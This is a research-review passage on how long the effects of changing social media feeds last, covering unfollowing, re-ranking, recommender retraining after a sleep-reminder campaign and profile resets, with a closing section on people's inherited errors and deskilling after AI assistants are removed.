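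The main obstacle is sample size. The 2023 switch-on experiment had about 600 people in each of its two groups, just enough to detect a shift of 0.12 SD. If half of that shift persists, detecting it with the same reliability would require four times as many people per group, or about 2,400. This design has four groups, so it needs about 9,600 people who use the chronological feed and stay to the end. YouGov contacted 13,265 people to find 1,206 of them, so at the same rate it would have to contact more than 100,000.

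Researchers could do the reset without X's help. The simplest method is to give people a list of the accounts they have added and ask them to unfollow those accounts. A browser extension could instead hide posts from those accounts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used an extension to rearrange, remove and add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, but only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed it kept it for at least a week. An extension of this kind also doesn't change what people see on their phones, so anyone who mostly reads X on a phone would get only part of the reset.

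The complexity scientist Philipp Lorenz-Spreen tells Stieler in *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine* that measuring long-term effects will take much larger field experiments. He says these could be run with the existing platforms, or on independent platforms built for research. He doubts that the existing platforms will cooperate, though the law could require them to. The social network Bluesky comes close to the second option because it lets outsiders build feeds that real users can subscribe to. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes one such feed for academic papers, recommends this as a way to run experiments without the company's permission. However, Bluesky's users may not resemble those of X, and people in different experimental groups would still influence one another.

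Even a successful experiment would cover only seven weeks of exposure. When people have used the algorithm for years, nobody knows whom they would have followed without it. X could come closest to reconstructing this if it has logged which follows began with a recommendation. It could then remove those follows for a random group of volunteers. Outside researchers have had to use a less precise method, paying people to unfollow partisan accounts regardless of how they came to follow them.

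## Unfollowing partisan accounts and re-ranking feeds: how long changed feelings last

Rathje and colleagues used this method in two field experiments on Twitter (now X), with 494 and 1,133 participants. They paid people a few dollars to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers, popular accounts that post divisive political content. According to *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, unfollowing improved feelings toward the other party by 23.5 percent compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. People who unfollowed the influencers also engaged with more accurate news and liked their feeds more, without engaging less with Twitter overall.

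Six months is a long time for this research. The 2020 deactivation experiment last measured political attitudes less than two months after participants could reactivate their accounts.

### Why an unfollow lasts

When a re-ranking experiment ends, the platform's ordinary ranking returns automatically, but an unfollow stays in place until the user follows the account again. So six months later, many people in the unfollowing group would still have received fewer hyperpartisan posts than the control group.

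The two groups still had different feeds at six months, so the result is not an after-effect. People may have come to see the other party differently, or they may have felt warmer only because they were reading fewer attacks on it, and would have been as hostile as before within days of following the old accounts again.

The second possibility is less discouraging than it sounds for anyone trying to correct a feed, because people rarely change whom they follow. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Only 0.52 percent of the ties ended each month. At that rate, 97 percent would last six months and half would last 11 years. The tendency to leave follow lists alone preserves follows gained through an algorithm, as on X in 2023, but it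 could also preserve the results of one round of unfollowing.

### Who followed the accounts again

In The Guardian's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (2025), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, one of the researchers, writes that nearly half of the participants declined to follow the accounts again after the study, so slightly more than half apparently followed at least some of them again.

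This makes the size of the lasting effect uncertain. Van Bavel reports the 23 percent improvement after one month. According to the study's abstract, the effects persisted for six months, but it doesn't give their size at that point. Suppose people's feelings depended entirely on whom they currently followed, and half of them re-followed every account they had dropped. The average improvement across the whole unfollowing group would fall from 23.5 percent to about 12 percent, which would still count as a persisting effect.

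Van Bavel also reports that people who kept the cleaner feed felt less animosity 11 months after the study. This is weaker evidence, because those people chose to keep it. For example, suppose unfollowing has no effect, and half of each group starts with an animosity score of 60 and the other half with 80. If only the milder half of the treatment group leaves the accounts unfollowed, those people will still score 60 eleven months later, 10 points below the control group's average of 70. An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this problem because it includes people who later followed the accounts again.

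Dropout could cause a similar bias, because people who resented losing the accounts may have been less willing to answer another survey six months later. The abstract omits the dropout rate, the margin of error for the six-month estimate, and which of the two experiments that estimate comes from.

Participants also knew what they had changed. Someone who has just accepted money to unfollow angry political accounts can guess what the researchers hope to find, and may report warmer feelings for that reason. This could have inflated the first result, though it seems less likely to affect answers six months later. The evidence that unfollowing improves feelings for a month is fairly good, but the six-month estimate is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

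### A week with fewer hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds for them. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could reorder the algorithmic feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

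For the first three days, the extension left feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, and each group had its own control group. The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people, including controls) | More hostile posts (529 people, including controls) |
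|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked the day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |

These results show that a feed's ranking can change political feelings within a week, an effect that the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram had not found. They provide very little evidence about how long the change lasts, because people could have had the ordinary ranking back for a day at most by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test persistence.

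The first column is weak evidence of fading. A third of the added warmth seems to be gone by the next day, but the margins of error for the two figures overlap almost completely, and the second column shows practically no decline.

In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by almost 4), and people who saw more reported the reverse. The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that these effects were probably short-lived. That is plausible, but the questions differed. In the feed, people rated how they felt at that moment. Afterward, they recalled how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, most of which they had spent with the altered feed. If they had been less angry all week, accurate answers should have reflected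 that even if the anger had since returned. The final survey may have missed the effect because its scale was coarse or people remembered poorly, rather than because the effect had faded.

A 91 percent cut in hostile posts changed feelings by about as much as a 23 percent increase did. If warmth depended only on current exposure, the cut should have had about four times the effect. Years of hostile posts may have left a dislike that a week without them could not remove. But the margins of error are wide enough to include a gain of 4 degrees from the cut and a loss of 1 from the increase, so the effects may have been proportional. The added posts, which agreed with people's own politics and came from other participants' feeds, may also have been more provocative than the posts the other group stopped seeing.

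Unlike the people who unfollowed influencers, these participants mostly didn't know what had changed. When the team asked, 74 percent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. They were therefore unlikely to be shaping their answers to please the researchers. When the experiment ended, most of them also had no new insight about their feeds to act on and no altered follow list to keep.

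### Five rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, led by Jonathan Stray, lasted much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, its browser extension gave each of 9,386 people either the platforms' ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit:

- Moving up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Doing the same while moving down insults and outrage.
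- Replacing some political posts with posts that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable and engaging.
- Adding posts from reliable news organizations of varied political leanings.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. All five estimates had the same sign, but only two were individually statistically significant: adding news (0.044 SD) and moving outrage down and constructive posts up (0.042 SD).

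The last survey ran from January 10 to 20, 2025, while the extension was still changing feeds. Stray and colleagues report no survey after the ordinary ranking returned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changed feelings lasted. They call the improvement sustainable, meaning that a platform could keep such a ranking running indefinitely. They think they measured the effect after it had settled, because participants had used the new rankings for three to four months by January, and they cite industry experience that users adjust within about three months. But an effect that is stable while a ranking is in place could still disappear soon after the ranking is withdrawn.

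If the effect does depend on the ranking, it will last only as long as a company is willing to keep it. The ranking had small drawbacks. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit (0.37 and 0.2 fewer minutes a day), though they spent slightly more on X (0.32 minutes).

The treated group still saw some feeds in their ordinary ranking, because the extension worked only on computers and the study accepted people who did as little as 30 percent of their social media use there. Participants who also used the apps on a phone switched between the two rankings, perhaps several times a day. The average effect may therefore be small because phone use diluted a larger one. It may also mean that the benefit of the altered feed lasted at least briefly after someone opened the ordinary one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

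There is also little sign that the effect grew with time. Months of altered ranking changed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, while in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment a week changed warmth toward the other party by about 2 degrees. The comparison is rough, since the rankings, platforms and measures differed, and Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X only on the web. But feelings that change within a week and then stay roughly level look more like a reaction to current posts than a slow accumulation, and such a reaction could also fade quickly.

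Stray's team could have tested this by returning a random half of the treated participants to the platform's own ranking and surveying everyone a few weeks later. On January 10, 5,294 people still had the extension, which could pass that ranking through unchanged, as it did for the control group. The test would have required no new recruits. Finding the original ones had cost more than $400,000 and meant contacting over 250,000 people. But only 3,739 people answered the January survey, and the full effect was just large enough to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a follow-up survey would probably have missed an after-effect half that size.

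Researchers can also get this control by building the feed themselves. Brady and colleagues did so on Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). Their engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content and made people worse at perceiving social norms, compared with a chronological feed and one designed to show a less extreme mix of posts. A team that runs all the feeds can put everyone back on the same one and continue surveying them.

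### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Television provides a comparison that involves no algorithm. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN. Fortune (2022) reports that the study had 763 participants and paid for up to seven hours of viewing a week. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), participants had been watching about 14 hours of Fox News a week and hardly any CNN, and 92 percent of them identified as Republicans. The researchers paid more than 300 of the participants to switch.

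PolitiFact reports that after four weeks, those viewers knew more about Donald Trump's positions, believed less misinformation about Joe Biden and were more aware that a channel chooses which topics to cover. They were also more critical of Trump and other Republican politicians, though Broockman stressed that they had not become a CNN audience. A typical participant might still like Trump but think he could be handling the pandemic better.

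Broockman and Kalla attribute these changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering, which they discussed with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Channels tend to report information that helps their own side and omit information that doesn't. Viewers of one channel may therefore be reasoning sensibly from incomplete facts, and can change their minds when another channel supplies the rest.

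Under this explanation, knowledge should outlast opinions once people go back to Fox News. Someone who has learned that a channel leaves things out could remember that for years. But judging how well Trump is handling the pandemic takes fresh information, because the pandemic keeps changing, and a returning viewer would again hear mostly one side. The four-week results cannot test this prediction, because the participants had just spent a month watching CNN.

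The experiment differs from unfollowing because people who stop being paid to watch CNN must choose a channel every time they turn on the television, and their old habit favors Fox News. Broockman told PolitiFact that such viewers are not looking for alternatives. People who have unfollowed an account get the changed feed every day without having to choose it again.

### What seems to separate lasting from fading effects

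In these experiments, the best evidence of lasting change comes from the case where the change to the feed could itself last. Similarly, in the household energy studies, much of the saving that continued after new residents moved in seemed to come from equipment left in the home. The nearest equivalent on social media is a follow list. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy asked Facebook users to add to this list, rather than remove accounts from it, by subscribing to news outlets from the opposing side. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, this reduced polarization by about 1 degree, less than either re-ranking experiment did. Subscriptions may therefore have a weaker effect than re-ranking, but they remain in place after the experiment ends.

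Feelings can sometimes stay changed without such support. *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* describes an experiment in which people received three brief treatments over a week, including accurate information about the other side's views and about what the parties have in common. Animosity was still lower at least a month later, both toward the other party in general and toward a member of that party whom the participant knew. The experiment didn't change people's feeds, so the lower animosity was an after-effect of the treatments. The treatments directly addressed people's beliefs about the other party, whereas moving a hostile post down a feed only keeps people from reading it.

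Lasting effects of this kind may be unusual. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which found that attempts to reduce polarization, most of them single sessions, improve feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees. The meta-analysis also raised serious doubts about how long the improvement lasts.

| Study | Latest reported measurement | What people faced at that point |
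|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | At least six months after unfollowing, still warmer | A feed without the accounts, unless they had followed them again |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One day after the re-ranking ended, about 2 degrees warmer or colder | The ordinary ranking, for a day at most |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Three to four months into the re-ranking, gap 1.5 degrees smaller | The new ranking on computers, the ordinary one on phones |
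| *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* | At least a month after the treatments, still less hostile | No further treatment |

Changed feelings last when people keep the changed feed or learn something specific about the other party. It is less certain that they last when people only see different posts for a while. This pattern rests on a handful of experiments that differ in almost everything else, and the doubt about temporary changes comes mostly from a lack of follow-up. Neither re-ranking experiment checked whether feelings later returned to their old level.

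Rathje and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. After six months, researchers would pay a random half of the people who had unfollowed the influencers to follow those accounts again, then check a month later whether that half still felt warmer than the control group. This test would be similar to the follow-list reset proposed for X, but in the opposite direction.

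## A recommender that kept what it learned from a one-week campaign

Effects can also last in a company's own records, which outside researchers rarely see. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) study such records from one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform encouraged people to stop watching and go to sleep. Late-night use rose instead, and two months later it was still higher than in a control group. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that this happened because the campaign had in effect retrained the recommender.

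### The sleep-reminder experiment

The app works much like TikTok. A video fills the screen and plays automatically, and a swipe brings up the next one. Each day, a typical user gets about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded videos, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time for bed. From April 29 to May 6, the platform made these videos more likely to appear in the feeds of a random tenth of its users. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one reminder appeared. Luo and colleagues analyzed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the rest, all active on the first day.

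About 18.5 percent of the treated users got a reminder. The rest were not on the app at that hour, or other videos still ranked higher. In the control group, 2.3 percent got one through the ordinary ranking.

During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75 percent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 percent more overall. These figures come from daily data, which treat each person's eight days as separate observations and so make the margins of error look smaller than they are. The weekly estimates are safer:

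| | Late-night use compared with control group | Total use compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Week 1 after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Week 3 after | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| Week 6 after | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| Week 8 after | +3.6% | Not significant |

The evidence on late-night use is strong in every week. Even in week 8, the confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 to 5 percent. The evidence is much weaker for total use, where the increase of about 1 percent is only marginally significant in weeks 1, 2 and 6 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero from week 7 on.

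After the campaign, both groups had the same ranking rule again, as in the post-period of Google's advertising experiments, so the remaining gap is an after-effect. The late-night gap shrank by nearly half between week 1 and week 8. If it was decaying exponentially toward zero, its half-life was a little over seven weeks, compared with just under five in the phone experiment.

The effect is surprisingly large for one clip of under 30 seconds. Only about 16 in every 100 treated users got a reminder because of the boost. If those users account for the whole difference between the groups, the weekly estimates imply that their late-night use rose by 87 percent in the campaign week and was still 22 percent higher in week 8. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large compared with those of other platform experiments. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed from the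 start, but a result like this needs repeating on another platform.

The campaign may have reduced late-night use among the third of users who had not been on the app at night in the week before. In this group, treated users were on the app slightly less at night than untreated users, but the difference was only marginally significant.

### How one video could change later recommendations

The platform gives each candidate video a score for each user and serves the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. During the campaign, the score of a sleep reminder was:

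score = f(user, video, context) + b

The first term is the ordinary score, where "user" is the person's profile, a long list of numbers that the system calculates from what the person has watched, liked and shared. "Context" includes the location, the season and the time of day. The second term, b, is a small bonus for treated users who were on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and had not yet received a reminder. The bonus could lift a reminder over the cutoff but did not guarantee it a place.

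When the campaign ended, b disappeared and the formula was the same as in April, but people's profiles may have changed. If someone watched an actor's reminder to the end at 2 a.m., the system added that response to the data it uses to update their profile. The old formula would then produce a different feed because the profile, one of its inputs, had changed.

Luo and colleagues use a simple model to explain why ordinary viewing had not already produced the same update. Let m be the system's estimate of how much a user likes celebrity content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let θ (theta) be how much the user really likes it. New data move the estimate part of the way toward the truth:

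new estimate = m + ω(θ − m)

The weight ω (omega) is larger when the data contain more information about the user's taste. Retraining has costs, so in the model the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

As an invented example, suppose m is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. In an ordinary week the user sees few celebrity videos and so reveals little about them. If ω is 0.1, the estimate moves by only 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same and the system keeps collecting little evidence that the user would like more of these videos. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, to 0.4, and the feed changes. The estimate does not return to 0.2 when the campaign ends.

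The model shows how a temporary push can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't explain why the effect then shrank by half in seven weeks. Later viewing may have diluted the campaign's data. Part of the effect may have come from a change in the users that wore off. The control group may also have caught up a little, since the system trains on everyone's responses together. Luo and colleagues note that if it did, the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

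The system is also unlikely to have learned so much from one response to one clip. The reminder may have started a chain in which the system showed another entertainment video, the user watched that too, and so on.

### Separating the system's changes from the users'

Luo and colleagues inferred the update from the feeds, without observing the profiles themselves. They sorted the recommendations into 38 categories. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9 percent higher in the treated group than in the control group, equivalent to a rise from 3.92 percent of the feed to about 4.07 percent. The shares of astrology and anime also rose, while those of books and cars fell. In general, the categories that gained most had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign, as one would expect if the system had started to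 treat the users more like those fans.

But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent, less than seven other categories did. The model also predicts the largest changes among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates are consistent with this prediction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

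Time of day could also explain the new mix. The category shares cover whole days, and the treated users were spending a larger share of their app time in the small hours. If the ordinary feed contains more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon, the shares of those categories would have risen even if no profile had changed. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this.

To separate the system's part from the users' part, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two factors:

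videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched

If the system changes and the users don't, the first factor should move and the second should stay put. (The split is not perfectly clean. Every swipe brings a new recommendation, so a person who stays longer also gets more of them, which is why the shares of each category are more informative than the counts.)

The mix of recommended categories changed, and people watched a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, usually by about 1 percent or less. Luo and colleagues attribute the higher watch rates to better choices within each category. A football fan, for example, might get more football and less tennis, and so watch a larger share of the sports videos.

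The other possibility is that the users had changed. Luo and colleagues consider whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities. If so, watch rates should have risen most for celebrity-related content, but they did not. A general change, such as a stronger attachment to the app, is harder to rule out, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot fully exclude" it. Their best counterargument is that the treated users did not watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select. Users who had become more attached to the whole app should have watched more of those too.

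That argument is weaker against a narrower change, such as a habit of swiping through short videos at 2 a.m., which someone can form without becoming any keener on live streams. Such a habit would also explain why the effect on late-night use was several times larger than the effect on total use. The system uses a person's profile all day, so a more accurate profile should make the feed more absorbing at lunchtime too. One could reply that the score takes account of the hour, so the system may have learned specifically what people like to watch at night.

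The experiment is good evidence that a week's intervention can have effects for two months after the ranking rule returns to normal, and moderate evidence that the stored profile was responsible for much of this. The platform could have measured the profile's contribution by excluding the campaign week's responses from the training data for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use had stayed just as high in that half, it would have shown that the users themselves had changed. Excluding the data would also be a sensible precaution for any platform that wants a campaign's effects to end when the campaign does.

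### YouTube accounts with no person behind them

Automated accounts provide a cleaner test of what a system retains, because software that plays videos from a list has no habits or opinions that could affect the result. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) ran such accounts on YouTube in early 2023 for *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

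Each account first replayed the viewing history of a real American who watched a lot of far-right news, for either 30 or 120 videos. It then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate, mainstream sources. The team used 44 far-right histories and recorded YouTube's sidebar and homepage recommendations after every video.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a moderate viewer's, and far-right videos disappeared from it soon afterward. The homepage also became politically neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch, when that comparison ended. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. The sidebar probably depends more on the video that is playing, and the homepage mostly on the account's history.

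Thirty videos is much more than an evening's viewing for many people. The histories came from a panel in which 48,026 people watched YouTube on a desktop computer, and only 4,583 of them watched 140 or more videos in 15 months. At that rate, 30 videos take more than three months. The automated accounts watched the equivalent of several months of videos in two or three days, so the experiment can't show whether YouTube's recommendations also shift simply because time passes.

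Even the homepage adjusted quickly compared with the after-effect in China, where eight weeks on the app at 120 videos a day amounts to more than 6,000 videos. The systems and measures differ, but so did the viewing after the change. The automated accounts watched moderate videos whatever YouTube recommended, so they never clicked on the far-right videos that remained on the homepage. People on the Chinese app could watch what their altered feeds recommended, and each of those videos would have reinforced the new profile. A stored profile may therefore fade quickly when the user's behavior contradicts it, but last for months when it encourages behavior that reinforces it.

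Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had some accounts watch only videos that YouTube recommended. These accounts watched less partisan videos than the people whose histories they had copied, especially when those people were heavy far-right viewers. So these viewers' own choices did more than their stored profiles to keep them watching far-right videos. All of these findings describe YouTube on desktop computers in early 2023, after the company had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content.

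### What a reset clears and what it leaves

Between runs, the YouTube team cleared each account's watch history. The next recommendations showed no sign of the topics the account had watched before, so in this case a user could remove most of what the recommender had stored.

Instagram has a tool for the same purpose. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024), it clears the recommended content in Explore, Reels and Feed, and recommendations then "start to personalize again over time". Users can also review the accounts they follow and unfollow some. According to Webwise, an Irish online-safety site, a reset does not change the follow list or the ads.

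On X, much of the algorithm's lasting influence seemed to be in the follow list. An Instagram user who skipped the optional step would get new suggestions from strangers but keep every account that earlier suggestions had led them to follow. Watching posts from those accounts could then make the new profile more like the old one.

A reset also gives people a blank profile instead of restoring the one they had before a particular policy came in, so they lose accurate information along with the rest. To undo the effect of one bad month of ranking, a company would need a copy of the earlier profiles, or a way to remove that month's data and recalculate them.

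Newer controls let people correct one item at a time. In October 2026, Facebook expanded its "Your Algorithm" tool so that users can add or remove topics from its list of their inferred interests, or describe in their own words what they want to see. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the main feed and Reels both respond immediately.

It is less clear how long the response lasts. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already has. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. If the reader removes the topic and later opens one related article, the system could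 treat that as new evidence of interest. Trattner argues that a removal should hold until the user changes it, or for a stated period, whatever the user watches in the meantime.

Some controls are temporary. Facebook and Instagram users can "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days, according to Meta's *User Control*, and the trade site PPC Land reports that requests to the algorithm on Threads, Meta's text-based network, last for three days. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Choosing that version bypasses the stored profile but may not delete it, so the old recommendations could return if the person switches back. Trattner explains that the act gives users no general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets,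 but the guidelines are voluntary.

Trattner proposes auditing these tools over time, for example by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Automated accounts like those used on YouTube would work well for this. All the accounts would remove a topic, then one set would avoid it while the other watched a single related video. If the topic came back only for the second set, the tool would be giving the recommender one more signal rather than correcting what it had learned.

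### Users' beliefs about the algorithm

Resetting a profile doesn't change what the user believes. Many people act on a theory of how their feed works, and they may still hold that theory after a company changes the feed.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such theories affect behavior. They built a music player and had 750 people use it for two sessions. Before the second session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the player learned their tastes. The researchers controlled which songs people got, so any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from what people believed. Those who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time.

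To test whether participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, the team promised only half of them personal recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that people were trying to get better recommendations for themselves. In a survey afterward, nearly half the participants described doing similar things on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them, and others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

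Cen and colleagues did not test what happens to these beliefs when an algorithm changes, and their model assumes that beliefs stay fixed. But a belief could outlast the system it describes. Suppose a person has learned never to tap on celebrity gossip because one tap used to fill the feed with it for a week. The company then changes its policy so that a single tap has little effect. Unless someone tells them, the person will keep avoiding gossip and never discover the change. The msn.com users who clicked on the wrong mail button corrected themselves within days, but they saw the wrong page open every time, whereas a person who avoids tapping gets no such feedback.

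The company's data would also be misleading, because the new policy would learn from people who still behaved as if the old one were in force. It would then treat this person as someone who dislikes gossip. Announcing the change might help if people read the announcement and believed it.

Wrong beliefs about the controls could also cause the opposite problem. A person who thinks that removing a topic from "Your Algorithm" is permanent has no reason to avoid the occasional video on it. If the system counts those views as interest, they could rebuild the part of their profile they meant to delete.

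## People after an AI assistant is taken away: errors, skills and beliefs

An AI assistant can still affect people's work after it is taken away. They may repeat its mistakes, be out of practice at tasks it did for them, or still believe things it told them. Some also become attached to a chatbot and miss it once it is gone. Researchers can measure these effects by removing the assistant and comparing its former users with people who never had it.

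Most of the assistants in these studies were not tuned to change their users. The developers of a program that spots growths in the bowel, for example, want it to spot them accurately, and any change in the doctor is a side effect. The studies therefore show what can last after people rely on a tool, but not what would last if a company had tuned the tool to make people depend on it.

### Repeating a biased AI's mistakes

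In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people play doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and a majority of dark cells meant that the patient was ill. Half the participants learned the opposite rule. Some people also saw a label from a supposed AI above each image. In the first two experiments, the label was right for five images in six but always wrong for images with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light cells. People without the AI classified about 94 percent of these 40/60 images correctly.

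In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 images, and about half of the people saw the AI's labels. Everyone then classified 25 more images without labels. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the labels and 40 without, some starting with the labels and others without them.

| Share of key images classified wrongly | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
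| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was present and by 13 points after it was removed, so about 45 percent of the effect remained. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell when the labels disappeared. No group in that experiment worked without AI throughout, but if such a group would have made errors on a steady 7 percent of the key images, about 87 percent of the effect remained.

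People also extended the error to a kind of image they had not seen before, with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, those who had just used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not used it yet. Noticing the AI's errors gave little protection, since 81 percent of participants in that experiment said they had noticed some. Practice didn't help much either, as people who had already done the task well by themselves followed the AI's wrong labels as often as everyone else.

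Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned the AI's error as if it were part of the rule. If they only needed time, their errors should have become rarer as they worked without the AI. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly between the first and second halves of the unassisted phase, but this is weak evidence because each half contained only five key images. The results for the equal-color images also fit the learning explanation better, because people who were merely inattentive would have had less reason to answer in line with the AI's error.

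Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but their data do not establish this. The unassisted phase directly followed the assisted one in the same task, so the experiments did not test whether the error would last until the next day. The participants were students and online volunteers using a rule they had learned minutes earlier. An experienced radiologist knows the rules for a diagnosis much better, though real diagnoses are rarely as clear-cut as counting colors.

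The same researchers have replicated the effect in new experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with nearly the same task, including the switch to working alone. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time reduced the inherited bias more than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who received it still made more errors with the AI's help than people who had no AI. A test by another team, with a different task and a week's delay, would add more evidence than another repetition.

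The supposed AI in these experiments was a fixed set of labels that did not optimize for anything. People picked up its bias because it was usually right and they stopped checking.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four centers that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three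 months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less focused and less motivated when working without the AI. They may have started to rely on its marker as a cue to look closely. Lost attention might return faster than lost knowledge, but the study cannot test this because the centers never withdrew the AI. A computer switched it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors always knew they would soon have it back.

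The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned doctors to get the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the fall could reflect the season, a trend already under way or a change in the patients. One known change in the patients began on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, when Poland suspended its national screening program and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The extra work may have made doctors hurry, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

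The detection rate with the AI switched on adds to the doubt, because at 25.3 percent it was also below the 28.4 percent from before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that randomized trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had already lost some of their skill.

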